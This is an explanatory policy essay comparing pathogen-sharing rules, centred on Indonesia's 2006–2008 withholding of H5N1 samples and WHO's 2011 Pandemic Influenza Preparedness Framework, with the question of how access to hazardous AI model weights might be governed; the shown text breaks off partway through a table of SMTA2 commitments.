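# International rules for sharing dangerous AI models, compared with the rules for sharing pathogen samples

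## Pathogen samples, model weights and the rules for sharing them

Rules on pathogen sharing determine who may obtain samples of a disease-causing organism, on what conditions, and what the recipient owes the country that supplied them. States have negotiated over biological material since the early 1990s and have quarrelled most about influenza, because flu vaccines depend on new virus samples from many countries. The underlying principle is access and benefit-sharing, in which a state or laboratory (the provider) supplies material on agreed conditions, and whoever works with it (the user) shares the gains.

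Powerful AI models raise a similar problem. Some could help an attacker break into computer networks or produce a biological weapon, but the same abilities are useful to people who defend against such attacks. So far, developers and national governments have mostly decided who gets access, as with the United States export order of June 2026 concerning Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. Whether international rules for sharing AI models could follow the pathogen rules depends first on how similar sharing a model is to sharing a virus.

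### From a patient to a vaccine

Influenza viruses change constantly, so a vaccine that worked two winters ago may protect poorly now. Vaccine manufacturers need to know which viruses are spreading around the world, and they can't learn this from patients in a single country. The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates the network that tracks these viruses, the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System (GISRS), which dates from 1952 and was called GISN until 2011. According to the US National Academies' report *Countering the Pandemic Threat Through Global Coordination on Vaccines* (2022), the network has about 143 national influenza centres in 101 countries and runs largely on informal trust. It handles 50,000 to 150,000 samples a week, according to training slides from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

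A case from 2024 shows how a virus enters this system. A young child returned to Australia from India and was admitted to a Melbourne hospital with a severe infection. Samples from the child's nose, throat and windpipe went to the WHO collaborating centre in the same city. Deng, Wille and colleagues found H5N1 bird flu there during routine sequencing, as they report in *Influenza A(H5N1) Virus Clade 2.3.2.1a*. Four of the virus's gene segments most resembled those of viruses in Bangladeshi poultry and wild birds. The child recovered, and WHO has since recommended the virus as the basis for a new vaccine candidate.

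More often, a sample goes first to a national influenza centre, which confirms that it contains influenza and identifies the type. The centre forwards only a selection to a WHO Collaborating Centre. *Operational guidance for sharing seasonal influenza viruses with WHO Collaborating Centres*, from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, recommends selecting from the previous four to eight weeks. Older viruses are of little use for choosing next season's vaccine. The guidance gives priority to viruses that the centre cannot subtype, clinically significant cases and unusual outbreaks.

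The collaborating centres do the work that most countries cannot afford, such as animal studies and experiments in high-containment laboratories. According to WHO's *Science, surveillance and solidarity* (2026), the seven centres are in six countries: Australia, China, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Report on influenza viruses received and tested* (Miller, Diefenbach-Elstob and colleagues, 2026) records that the Melbourne centre alone received 12,180 samples from 47 laboratories in 23 countries during 2024. Four-fifths came from Australia, but Fiji, Brunei and Timor-Leste each sent 300 or more.

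Staff at the centre grow the virus in cells and test whether existing vaccines would still match it. They take serum from ferrets infected with a reference strain and measure how well its antibodies stop the new virus from clumping red blood cells. The two viruses count as similar if the serum is no more than four times weaker against the new virus than against the reference strain. In 2024 about 12% of the H3N2 viruses failed this test, compared with under 2% of the H1N1 viruses. WHO's experts pool such results from all the centres every February and September and recommend strains for the coming season.

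NIBSC, a British standards laboratory, explains that manufacturers cannot use a recommended influenza virus directly because wild viruses grow too slowly in the eggs or cells used to make vaccines. Its staff therefore infect eggs with both the wild virus and one that grows well, then look for offspring with the surface of the first and the growth of the second. NIBSC is one of only three laboratories in the world that make these candidate vaccine viruses for seasonal vaccines. For highly dangerous bird strains, laboratories use reverse genetics, a patented technique that also weakens the virus. Collaborating centres check the candidates and release them on request, according to WHO's *Global Influenza Programme*, while regulatory laboratories prepare the reagents for measuring a vaccine's strength. CDC's *Selecting Viruses for the Seasonal Influenza Vaccine* estimates that manufacturers then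 need at least six months to produce large quantities.

Because the chain is this long, a delay at the first step can mean fewer doses at the last. The system also prepares vaccine candidates against animal viruses that have not begun to spread between people, for which there are few sources of material. Six countries reported 25 human infections with animal influenza between late September 2025 and late February 2026, according to AMSA International's *Recommendations for influenza vaccine composition for the 2026-2027 northern hemisphere season* (2026), a repost of a WHO release. If one of those six had declined to send samples, the other five could not easily have replaced them.

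### What a sequence adds and what it replaces

Sequence data is the genetic code of an organism stored as a computer file. It can be sent in seconds, and it lets a laboratory place a virus on a family tree, see which branches are growing and spot known mutations. The file is enough to answer some questions. For example, the Melbourne centre screened 1,825 H3N2 viruses for resistance to the drug baloxavir by reading one gene, and found warning signs in 18. For the older drugs oseltamivir and zanamivir, the centre tested live virus, then used sequencing to explain the resistant cases.

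The ferret test needs live virus too. A sequence shows which parts of the surface have changed, but experiments are needed to show how much a change matters to antibodies, and CDC's *Influenza Virus Genome Sequencing and Genetic Characterization* describes the two kinds of evidence as working together. Regulators also require the viruses used to develop human flu vaccines to come directly from a patient's sample, grown in eggs or approved cells, as Miller and colleagues note in describing their work on seasonal strains. In 2024 the Melbourne centre managed to grow 38 of the 62 viruses it tried in eggs and 54 of the 126 it tried in an approved cell line, so a laboratory that wants one good candidate needs a fair number of samples.

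This dependence on physical samples has weakened, because a sequence file can sometimes replace a shipment of a new and dangerous strain. In 2013 Chinese scientists immediately released the sequences of the first human H7N9 viruses, and other laboratories used them to build candidate vaccine viruses within weeks, according to *GISAID*, an article on the database that carried the files.

### Weights, downloads and hosted access

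An AI model turns an input, such as a question, into an output by running it through a very large set of numbers called the model weights. The developer sets these weights through training, which means adjusting them over an enormous number of examples until the model produces the intended outputs. The result is a file that is expensive to produce but costs little to copy.

A developer can keep a model's weights private and let people use the model through its servers, which is called hosted access. Users send inputs and receive outputs, and the developer can monitor what they do and cut off their access. Or the developer can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model an open-weight model. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from the United States government's telecommunications agency, describes the effects of publishing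 the weights. Users can fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data, at a small fraction of the original cost. They can also run it on their own machines, so a hospital does not have to send patient records to an outside company. But the developer can no longer monitor or control how the model is used. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central point at which anyone could later withdraw the file.

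Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, and anyone can then share the altered copy. Hosted models can be abused too, since users find prompts that get around the safeguards and some developers sell fine-tuning as a hosted service. But a developer who discovers this abuse can still intervene.

Many arrangements fall between the two. A developer might give weights to vetted researchers and a chat window to everyone else. This is a form of managed access, in which only verified users get the tool and checks are stricter for more dangerous tools. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, break any such decision into which parts of a model a developer shares, what people may do with them, and who those people are. Their scheme is more useful than the usual contrast between open and closed models, and it would apply to a virus bank about as well as to an AI company.

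The comparison with pathogens gets harder because the materials are copied differently. Multiplying a virus takes eggs or cells, trained staff and, for dangerous strains, a high-containment laboratory. Genetic sequences and model weights are both easy to copy, but somebody has to turn a sequence back into a virus before it can infect anyone, while weights work as soon as the recipient loads them onto suitable computers. The largest models need data-centre hardware, which slows some recipients down, and NTIA points out that takedown requests are more likely to work against models of that size. Even so, weights are much more like a sequence than a vial of virus, and misusing them doesn't require the laboratory work that a sequence does.

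Most model weights are harmless enough to need no special rules. The rules are needed for hazardous AI artifacts, which are model weights, and where relevant training data or tools, that could give serious help in cyberattacks or biological attacks. This definition is close to the American government's 2023 definition of a "dual-use foundation model", which NTIA used, but that one covered only models with at least tens of billions of parameters. A size threshold would miss a small specialised model trained on viral genomes, as well as the dataset behind it.

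Judging whether a risk is serious requires a baseline. NTIA counted only marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already do with existing technology, including hosted models. By that test, a model file, unlike a smallpox sample, can be hazardous one year and unremarkable two years later, once stronger models are freely available.

### Three aims that conflict

Sharing rules may serve three aims: to give access to people who study a hazard or defend against it, to ensure that those who supply the material get something in return, and to keep the material from people who would misuse it.

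The case for access to influenza samples rests on the chain described above, along with test kits and monitoring for drug resistance, which WHO's *Virus sharing* lists among the reasons for sending samples abroad. The purpose of WHO's 2011 framework for pandemic influenza viruses is to promote virus sharing and, "on an equal footing", the fair sharing of the resulting benefits, according to *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos*. That statement of purpose does not mention misuse.

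The first two aims conflict because a provider's bargaining power is greatest before the sample leaves the country, which is also when foreign laboratories need the sample most. From late 2006, Indonesia used this power by refusing to send H5N1 samples, in pursuit of better access to vaccines. China made the opposite choice with its 2013 release, which immediately gave defenders what they needed but gave up China's strongest source of bargaining power.

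In AI, the sharpest conflict is between access and the prevention of misuse. Kembery and colleagues give the example of a group that needs to fine-tune a model to adapt it to a language with few written texts. If the developer publishes the weights, the group can do this, but people who want to remove the safeguards get the same access, and the developer gives away something it could have charged for. If the developer allows only hosted use, the group may be unable to adapt the model, and safety researchers may be unable to look inside it, which they often need to do. Kembery and colleagues admit that there is little evidence on the size of these gains and losses, and that much of the argument about access rests on theory.

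The parties' positions also differ. In the dispute over flu samples, poorer countries that provided the samples opposed manufacturers in richer countries. Powerful AI models typically come from well-funded companies that can already set a price. A government that asks for a share of AI's benefits usually cannot base its claim on a sample it provided.

### Article 15 of the Convention on Biological Diversity

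The legal language for these bargains comes from the Convention on Biological Diversity, a conservation treaty that opened for signature in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. It entered into force on 29 December 1993 and has 196 parties, according to the treaty record in the United Nations' *Convention on Biological Diversity* (1992). The United States, which hosts two of the seven influenza collaborating centres, is not a party because of opposition in the Senate, Scientific American reports.

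The core provisions are in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Article 15. Access to Genetic Resources*:

- **Sovereignty.** States have sovereign rights over their natural resources, so national governments decide who gets access to genetic resources, under national law.
- **Prior informed consent.** A user needs the consent of the providing state beforehand, unless that state decides otherwise.
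- **Mutually agreed terms.** Provider and user settle the conditions between them, for access and for the sharing of benefits alike.

Parties must also take measures to share research results and commercial benefits fairly with the provider, and must try to carry out the research with the provider's full participation. The article does not require any state to withhold its resources, and under its second paragraph parties must try to make access easier for environmentally sound uses. It does not settle who owns a sample, but it allows the providing state to refuse access, which lets that state bargain over the terms.

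The treaty defines genetic material as material of "plant, animal, microbial or other origin" that contains functional units of heredity, which clearly covers a flu virus. Fidler (2008), in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, argues that the virus does not fit the treaty's purpose, which was to protect resources that communities had tended and understood, and to stop foreign companies from profiting from that effort. Nobody in Indonesia cultivated H5N1; it invaded the country, and policy aimed to get rid of it. Fidler adds that the convention's own parties had treated bird flu as a threat to biodiversity.

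The Melbourne case also raises a practical difficulty, because it is not obvious which of three governments should have given consent. Article 15 covers resources that come from their country of origin or from a party that acquired them in accordance with the convention. The child had travelled in India, the nearest relatives of half the virus's genes were in Bangladesh, and an Australian laboratory identified the virus. The same difficulty will often arise with viruses that birds and airline passengers carry between countries.

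Files fit the definition less well than viruses do. The definition refers to "material", which left room for a long dispute over whether it covers sequence data, including under the Nagoya Protocol, the convention's later agreement on access and benefit-sharing. Model weights contain no units of heredity, so Article 15 gives no government a claim over them, and any similar right to consent or to a share would need new law. Fidler's point about effort is also reversed for weights, which exist only because somebody invested heavily in making them.

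Fidler has the stronger argument about purpose in the case of viruses, but the wording was enough for a government that wanted to withhold samples. Such a government also faced few opposing rules, since GISN relied on custom and goodwill, and no treaty in force in 2006 expressly required a country to hand over a flu virus.

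## Indonesia's refusal to share bird flu samples, 2006–2007

H5N1 bird flu was spreading among Indonesian poultry by the end of 2003, and the first human cases followed in July 2005. Raveché's *International public health diplomacy and the global surveillance of avian influenza* reproduces WHO's counts for Indonesia: 20 cases and 13 deaths in 2005, 55 cases and 45 deaths in 2006, and 41 cases and 36 deaths in 2007. In both 2006 and 2007, almost half of the world's confirmed human cases were in Indonesia, so laboratories tracking the virus needed Indonesian samples more than any others.

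### From open sharing to refusal

According to the official Indonesian account, the government shared its samples in the usual way until the end of 2006, sending clinical specimens to two laboratories in WHO's network, one at the CDC in Atlanta and the other at Hong Kong University. That account is *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (2008), a paper by Sedyaningsih, Isfandari and two colleagues, one of them the health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari. *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses* (2008), from CIDRAP News, a news service at the University of Minnesota, summarises the paper in detail.

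The officials complained that the network had broken WHO's own rules. They quoted guidance from March 2005 under which WHO's reference laboratories would seek the originating country's permission before publishing results, and would not pass viruses outside the network without it. From April 2006, foreign scientists presented analyses of Indonesian viruses at international meetings without asking or telling Indonesia. Others offered Indonesian experts co-authorship only when a manuscript was nearly finished.

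In May 2006 eight members of one family fell ill and seven died, which raised fears that the virus had begun to spread between people. Critics abroad attacked Indonesia for releasing genetic data only to a small circle of researchers. The government responded by having its sequences placed in GenBank, a public database. It also decided that its own laboratories would confirm human cases from then on, but it still sent samples to the CDC for risk assessment and vaccine development.

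Late in 2006, a journalist confirmed to Indonesian officials that an Australian company planned to make an H5N1 vaccine from a virus that Indonesia had given to the network. Nobody had asked for Indonesia's consent. Fidler reports that WHO also acknowledged patent applications on modified versions of shared H5N1 viruses, made without the consent of the countries that had supplied them. Hammond, a critic of the WHO system writing for the campaign group GRAIN, counted the international applications that named H5N1 in a claim for a flu vaccine and found one before 2006, five in 2006 and eleven in 2007. Most of these came after Indonesia had stopped sharing, and an application is not yet a patent. But Indonesia's complaint was hard to dismiss, because two of WHO's own collaborating centres were among those making patent claims on H5N1 viruses.

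WHO declined to comment on the Indonesian paper. The 2005 guidance had meanwhile disappeared from WHO's website. An Indonesian official said the country had backed away from sharing again because the guidance was removed, according to *WHO Moves Closer To Guidelines On Avian Flu Sharing, Access* (Gerhardsen, 2007).

Accounts differ on whether Indonesia stopped sharing samples in December 2006 or January 2007. WHO received its last Indonesian viruses at the end of 2006, and the Indonesian paper places the "drastic decision" to withhold specimens in January. David Heymann, WHO's acting head of communicable diseases, confirmed the halt to reporters on 6 February, according to CIDRAP News' *System for global pandemic vaccine development challenged* (2007).

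Other countries shared Indonesia's discontent. China had refused to share flu samples for a time in 2006, complaining that Western scientists took the credit for Chinese discoveries. At a meeting of WHO's Executive Board in January 2007, Suwit Wibulpolprasert of Thailand objected that poor countries were sending viruses to rich countries, which used them to make drugs and vaccines: "And when pandemic occurs, they survive and we die." Bahrain's delegate wanted each region to get a fixed percentage of any pandemic vaccine, in proportion to its population. The board still approved a draft resolution that would have barred laboratories in the network from imposing agreements that might slow sharing.

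### Promises to resume

On 7 February 2007 Indonesia signed a memorandum of understanding with the American company Baxter. It looked as though the government had withdrawn its viruses from a public network in order to sell them. Heymann had told reporters that the deal would give a single manufacturer rights to the viruses, but Baxter's spokesperson said that the memorandum was not a contract and gave the company no exclusive rights, and that Baxter had received no samples (Gerhardsen, 2007, *Indonesian Avian Flu Stance Reveals Potential Weakness In Global System*). The company already had an H5N1 vaccine in trials, made from a Vietnamese strain obtained free through WHO. Raveché describes a firmer bargain, in which Indonesia would supply specimens in return for equipment and technical help. The two sides may have been aiming for this, but Baxter's description is the better guide to what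 they signed in February.

Supari and Heymann issued a joint statement on 16 February, when Indonesia had recorded 81 cases and 63 deaths. Indonesia agreed to resume "responsible, free and rapid sharing". WHO supported Indonesia's talks with vaccine companies and promised to look at ways of distributing pandemic vaccines more fairly, including material transfer agreements, which are contracts that accompany a sample. The two sides immediately disagreed about when sharing would resume. Fidler (2007), in *Indonesia's Decision to Withhold Influenza Virus Samples from the World Health Organization*, notes that Heymann hoped for samples within a week or two, while Supari expected to send them only once the new arrangements were in place.

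US Embassy Jakarta's *Cablegate* (2007), a leaked American diplomatic cable, reports that on 14 February the ministry had also told the hospitals that treated bird flu patients to send all specimens to the national research institute and to share none without the minister's consent. The cable also describes a telephone call on 27 February between Supari and WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan. Supari would resume sharing once WHO confirmed in writing that it would use the samples only to assess health risks and not for commercial purposes, but Indonesia still sent no samples.

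A month later WHO and Indonesia brought together officials from about 20 affected countries in Jakarta, and Supari announced that samples would go to WHO "immediately". News agencies reported that WHO had promised in return not to give samples to companies without the source country's permission. But WHO's own statement, quoted in CIDRAP News' *WHO, Indonesia reach accord on virus sharing* (2007), was weaker. Heymann promised that WHO would share viruses with manufacturers only "after consultation with" the minister, which did not give Indonesia a veto. The Jakarta Declaration, from a high-level meeting the same week, called for transparent, fair and equitable virus sharing (Irwin, *Indonesia, H5N1, and Global Health Diplomacy*), but it did not settle whether WHO needed a country's consent to pass on its samples. Indonesia went on withholding samples and asked for a written guarantee.

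### Resolution WHA60.28

The dispute then moved to the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states. On 15 May 2007 Supari told the delegates that Indonesia had resumed sharing by sending specimens to the collaborating centre in Tokyo. According to CIDRAP News (2007), 17 developing countries introduced a resolution there that would have required researchers and vaccine developers to obtain a source country's informed consent before using its viruses. The United States had its own proposal, and a drafting group negotiated in private for six days.

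The assembly adopted resolution WHA60.28 on 23 May. WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness* (2008) gives the full text. Member states committed to sharing viruses promptly and benefits fairly. They asked Director-General Chan to establish an international vaccine stockpile, devise ways of distributing pandemic vaccine at affordable prices, commission a report on patents, and convene a working group to draft standard terms for sharing viruses.

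Indonesia got much less than it asked for on consent. Its first draft included the phrase "prior informed consent" from the Convention on Biological Diversity. The final text mentions neither the phrase nor the convention, although its preamble recognises "the sovereign right of States over their biological resources". In an international health emergency, all flu vaccine manufacturers were to have full access to the pandemic vaccine viruses that WHO's centres developed. The working group was also to follow the principle that anyone who wanted a virus for purposes outside the laboratories' terms of reference would have to apply to the country it came from. The group had yet to rewrite those terms, so it was unclear how much this principle would cover. Assembly resolutions also do not bind states, and Heymann said countries would make exceptions if they wished.

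WHO received three Indonesian samples that spring. In August Heymann announced that they contained no live virus, only genetic material that a PCR test could detect. An Indonesian official replied that the samples were good enough to show whether the virus had mutated, and that the country would send more only when a formal system guaranteed fair access to vaccines (CIDRAP News, *Indonesia to keep withholding virus samples for now*, 2007). In September Indonesia sent samples from two fatal cases in Bali, and in February 2008 it sent another 12.

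There are two explanations for the February shipment. Raveché cites a report that Indonesia had received assurances about its rights to any resulting vaccines. Clinica's *Indonesia shares flu virus samples as crisis persists* cites a British newspaper's report that President Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono was reacting to Supari's accusations that the United States was misusing samples. The shipment did not restore regular sharing, and Irwin records that Indonesia shared no samples with the network in 2009.

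### Viral sovereignty

Indonesia's position became known as "viral sovereignty", a phrase that its defenders and critics used differently. Somantri and Siahaan, Indonesian diplomats in Geneva, defined it in *International solidarity secures global health* (2008) as an affected country's right to decide whether its own or other laboratories would study a virus, to know where the samples went, and to share in the benefits. They insisted that it did not mean refusing to share samples. In a Nature interview, *Q&A* (Butler 2007), Supari said that Indonesia would provide viruses for research, but that a company wanting to make a vaccine from them would have to negotiate.

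The American diplomat Richard Holbrooke and the science writer Laurie Garrett described viral sovereignty as the idea that a government could own a deadly virus even though it crossed borders and threatened everyone. In *When “Sovereignty” Risks Global Health*, published by Project Syndicate, they called the idea "morally reprehensible" and urged political leaders to take strong action against it. They also wrote that since 2005 Indonesia had shared samples from only two of its more than 135 patients. This figure is hard to believe, because WHO dated the halt to the end of 2006 and the dispute began over a vaccine made from a virus that Indonesia had shared. The figure may describe only the period after the halt, but even then it leaves out the shipment of February 2008.

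Indonesia based its position on the biodiversity convention, which no government had previously invoked explicitly over access to a human pathogen, according to *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*. Fidler argues that the convention was meant for resources that communities had nurtured, and also points to its definition of biological resources, which refers to their use or value for humanity. A dangerous flu virus is valuable to humanity because countries share it widely for surveillance and vaccine development, so a right to withhold it works against the sharing that makes it valuable.

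This argument supports sharing samples, but it is weaker as an argument against paying for them. A virus that nobody wants to conserve can still be worth a great deal to a vaccine manufacturer, and a country could claim part of that value. Indonesia also didn't strictly need the convention because, as Fidler explains, states control what is in their territory unless they have agreed to limits. The more important question was whether Indonesia had agreed to any.

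### What counted as "public health information"

The International Health Regulations (2005), WHO's treaty on detecting and containing outbreaks, were the most likely source of such a limit. The 1969 version did not cover influenza. The new regulations took effect on 15 June 2007, in the middle of the dispute. They mattered somewhat even before then, because a state that has accepted a treaty must not defeat its purpose before it takes effect. Indonesia had accepted the regulations by letting the December 2006 deadline for objections pass.

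Article 6 requires governments to give WHO timely and detailed "public health information" about any event that might become an international emergency. The regulations don't define the term, and Indonesia had a duty to share virus samples only if the term includes them.

The American delegation took the broad view, telling the assembly that all countries had to share samples "without preconditions" and that withholding them would violate the regulations. Chan said countries that did not share bird flu viruses would "fail" the regulations, and told delegates at the close, "My responsibilities in implementing the IHR depend on this sharing." Fidler sets out the best case for this view. The regulations exist to protect the world from epidemics, and WHO can't assess a new flu virus without having it. In 2006 the assembly had also urged governments to send biological materials to the collaborating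 centres. A duty to share samples for risk assessment would still leave countries free to bargain over the vaccines that companies made from them.

The narrow view relies on the ordinary meaning of "information", which covers facts and knowledge but not virus samples. Article 6 lists examples such as laboratory results, case numbers and the health measures a government has taken, none of which is a physical sample. Article 46 does cover biological substances, but it commits governments only to ease their transport, subject to national law. An earlier draft would have obliged states to provide "public health information, materials and samples" after a suspected deliberate release. The negotiators dropped that provision, but they evidently saw the three as different things. The 2006 resolution also urged countries to share both information and biological materials, which would be redundant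 if information included materials.

The narrow view is stronger, mainly because of the drafting history. The negotiators knew that countries had been slow to share samples of dangerous pathogens, and still left samples out of the regulations. According to Hammond, they discarded a draft duty to share disease agents because of American objections. Fidler concluded in his February 2007 essay that withholding viruses would not breach the regulations, though his later article sets out both views without choosing between them. A WHO spokesperson told Gerhardsen in March 2007 that there was no binding requirement to share samples. CIDRAP News (2007) reported that on the day of the vote the American health secretary, Mike Leavitt, said only that withholding viruses was inconsistent with "the spirit of the legal obligations", a weaker charge than his delegation had made.

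The assembly left the question open by reaffirming both the regulations and national sovereignty. Fidler thinks this suited both sides. Indonesia would have lost its bargaining position if the assembly had ruled against it, and a ruling in its favour would have allowed every other government to withhold samples too.

### Why withholding the samples worked

Indonesia had no clear duty to share the viruses, and nobody could get them out of its hospitals and laboratories without the government's cooperation. Fidler cites the saying that possession is nine-tenths of the law, and observes that once a state also claims sovereignty, those who need the material have to bargain for it.

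Holding the samples gave Indonesia bargaining power because laboratories could not get the same viruses elsewhere. Indonesia had 41 of the 83 H5N1 cases confirmed in 2007. Egypt had the next most, with 23, but researchers could not use Egyptian viruses to track how the Indonesian ones were changing. In 2016, by contrast, Brazil's laws on biological material delayed foreign access to Zika samples, but the virus then spread to Puerto Rico, where American researchers could collect it without negotiating with Brazil.

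Genetic sequences could not fully replace virus samples. When Indonesia began putting its H5N1 sequences in a new database in May 2008, the virologist Richard Webby welcomed the step but said that scientists' ability to predict a virus's properties from its sequence was "embarrassingly poor". The antibody tests used to choose vaccine strains still needed live virus. Another virologist, Adolfo Garcia-Sastre, was more hopeful. He told CIDRAP News that laboratories could use sequences to make materials for such tests (*Experts welcome Indonesia's vow to share H5N1 data*, 2008).

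Indonesia's monopoly had limits, however, because the network already held Indonesian viruses from 2005 and 2006, including the one that prompted the quarrel, and companies could keep developing vaccines from those. Indonesia controlled the supply of current strains, which matter most when a virus is changing and people fear that it will soon spread easily between humans. WHO had said in 2005 that H5N1 met every condition for a pandemic except spreading easily between humans. People continued to fear that it would, because about a quarter of the 116 Indonesian patients up to the end of 2007 belonged to clusters of blood relatives.

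Many people also saw Indonesia's grievance as fair, which made the country harder to isolate. Somantri and Siahaan wrote that Europe and North America had 90% of the world's flu vaccine capacity and 10% of its population. Even some critics of the refusal thought the answer was to offer more vaccine. Garrett and Fidler's *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* (2007) called the refusal potentially dangerous, but proposed a stockpile of more than 500 million doses in Hong Kong, with guaranteed purchases to encourage manufacturers to expand. It warned that without a settlement, threatened countries might take the matter to the UN Security Council.

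### What the refusal cost

For most of 2007 WHO's laboratories could not properly track the virus in Indonesia, the country with the most new cases. They could not run antibody tests on current strains or check live virus for drug resistance. In August Heymann said Indonesia was the only country not sharing samples from its human cases and was putting "the public health security of the whole world at risk". CIDRAP News' *WHO* (2007) reports that he also warned Indonesians that vaccines might not protect them against their own strains.

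The dispute later spread from sharing samples to reporting cases. In June 2008, when the count had reached 133 cases and 108 deaths, Supari said that the ministry would no longer promptly notify international health authorities of each case. Reuters reported that the ministry would announce deaths only every six months, according to CIDRAP News' *Indonesia quits offering prompt notice of H5N1 cases* (2008). This was arguably worse than withholding samples. Whatever the regulations require for samples, they clearly require prompt notification of human cases of a new flu subtype, and without it other countries may not know that there is an outbreak.

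It is much harder to show that the refusal harmed anyone's health. H5N1 did not cause a pandemic in these years, and neither Heymann nor Garrett and Fidler identified an outbreak that spread, or a vaccine that failed, because Indonesian viruses were missing. They argued that withholding the viruses was risky, which was reasonable because nobody can know what mutations laboratories would have found in them. Indonesia answered that it now had its own high-containment laboratory and could assess the risk at home. That would have reassured other countries more if they had been able to check the results.

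### What Indonesia obtained, and when

Indonesia's leverage could win promises about future supply, but the country did not get vaccines in 2007 and could hardly have done so, because the world lacked the capacity to make enough. WHO estimated that in an emergency the world's factories could make at most 1.5 billion doses of a single-strain vaccine, for more than six billion people. Heymann thought it might take five years before there was enough "to begin to talk about equitable sharing".

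Indonesia's first material gain was a share of $18 million from Japan and the United States to help six developing countries make their own flu vaccine. Raveché presents the grants as an incentive for Indonesia to resume sharing. But in 2006 WHO had published its plan to expand vaccine production, so some of this money might have come even if Indonesia had kept sharing samples.

Indonesia's political gains are easier to trace to its refusal. In November 2007 delegates from about 100 countries met in Geneva to carry out the May resolution. They failed to agree on a sharing system, but in an interim statement they acknowledged "a breakdown of trust" and said that existing arrangements were not fair or transparent enough. WHO was to immediately start disclosing the movements of shared viruses, build a permanent tracking system, and appoint an advisory group to monitor the network. Countries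 would continue to share viruses "consistent with national laws and regulations", which Supari took to mean that Indonesia could assert its rights over its samples.

Supari's main outstanding demand was that every sample come with a contract. According to Hammond, American negotiators at first rejected this as too burdensome, even though laboratories in the United States routinely exchanged flu viruses under detailed contracts. They agreed at the end of 2007, on the understanding that the documents would be called "standard terms and conditions". By 2009 negotiators had agreed on most of a draft framework, but not on whether the contract would bind a third party who received the virus from the original recipient, or what a country could do if someone used its virus for an unauthorised purpose. A standard contract, with commitments of vaccine and money from manufacturers, came only with the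 2011 settlement, more than four years after Indonesia stopped sending samples.

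## The Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011

The Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework (PIP Framework) ties the sharing of potentially pandemic flu viruses to vaccines and money. When the draft reached the World Health Assembly in May 2009, several significant areas were unresolved, according to WHO, including the standard material transfer agreement (SMTA), the contract that Indonesia had demanded for every sample. The assembly asked the Director-General to arrange a process for resolving these areas and to report back by January 2010. In June 2009, WHO declared an influenza pandemic.

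### The vaccine shortage of 2009

In 2006, WHO set a goal of having enough vaccine for two billion people within six months of manufacturers receiving a pandemic strain. By 1 December 2009, six months after receiving the H1N1 strain, manufacturers had made 534 million doses, according to a WHO survey that CIDRAP News summarised in 2010. WHO had projected five billion doses a year in the spring of 2009 but expected three billion by September, according to UN News' *H1N1 vaccine may now cover more people, but still inadequate, UN warns* (2009). Manufacturers eventually expected to make about 1.37 billion in the first 12 months.

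The vaccine virus grew poorly in eggs, yielding about two-thirds less than seasonal strains usually do. Some regulators were reluctant to approve adjuvants, additives that let manufacturers put less virus material in each dose. Demand also fell because the vaccine came late and the pandemic was moderate. Factories went back to making seasonal vaccine.

Wealthy countries had reserved much of the vaccine supply before the pandemic or shortly after it began. The United States alone had ordered 195 million doses, PBS (2009) reported. Most developing countries had no vaccine before January 2010. WHO sought 200 million donated doses for them, and manufacturers pledged more than 80% of that, according to their trade federation, IFPMA (2011). But a manufacturer can pledge doses without committing to a delivery date, and can fill every other order first.

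The 2011 contract deals with this problem by offering manufacturers the option of giving WHO a share of "real time" production, meaning doses as they leave the factory during the emergency rather than what is left after earlier orders are filled. It is hard to prove that the shortage led to this wording, since poorer countries had been asking for guaranteed vaccine since 2007. Still, the contract was among the main items unsettled when the pandemic began, and its central promise addresses what went wrong. Other parts of the text are visibly older, such as a clause that requires the Director-General to prepare proposals on vaccine distribution for the assembly "in 2010", a year before the assembly adopted the document.

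The working group reached agreement early on 16 April 2011, according to Shashikant, who followed the talks for the Third World Network, an advocacy group. The assembly adopted the Framework on 24 May.

### What the laboratories agree to

WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework* (2011) covers flu viruses that have infected humans and whose haemagglutinin, the surface protein that vaccines target, differs from that of seasonal strains. A country that finds such a virus should quickly send material to a WHO collaborating centre or H5 reference laboratory of its choice. Where feasible, it should send material from every case and include live virus. Indonesia's three samples from spring 2007 did not contain live virus.

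A country that sends material consents in advance to WHO's laboratories passing it on under the standard contracts. Indonesia had wanted to decide case by case. A country may still make its own deal with a company, as Indonesia tried to do with Baxter, provided that it gives priority to supplying the same material to WHO's laboratories.

The first contract, SMTA1, covers transfers between laboratories inside GISRS, the WHO-coordinated flu network. Under WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreement 1 (SMTA 1)*, a laboratory must record its shipments in a publicly viewable online tracking system. It may pass the virus to other network laboratories on the same terms, and to outsiders only if they have signed the second contract, SMTA2. It must also actively involve scientists from the originating laboratory in researching the virus and writing up the results, and credit them. Indonesian officials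 had complained in 2006 about the lack of such involvement and credit.

Laboratories "should" not seek intellectual property rights on the materials, which is weaker wording than the "shall" used for the duties on credit and participation. The clause does not affect rights obtained before the Framework was adopted.

A laboratory that accepts WHO's terms of reference for the network also accepts the SMTA1 contract, without having to sign it. If a laboratory seriously breaks the terms, the Director-General can suspend or revoke its WHO designation. That would hurt a collaborating centre, which receives viruses from abroad because of its designation, but WHO would have good reason to hesitate because it would lose one of its seven centres.

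### What companies and universities owe

SMTA2 is a contract between WHO and anyone outside the network who receives the material. The recipient's obligations depend on what it makes. The table combines the options in the 2011 text with the numbers of signed contracts from WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts*.

| Recipient | Minimum commitment | Options | Contracts signed |
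|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers of vaccines or antivirals | Two options | Donate at least 10% of real-time pandemic vaccine production; reserve at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices; donate antiviral courses; reserve antiviral courses at affordable prices; license technology to developing-country manufacturers at fair royalties; license it royalty-free | 15 |
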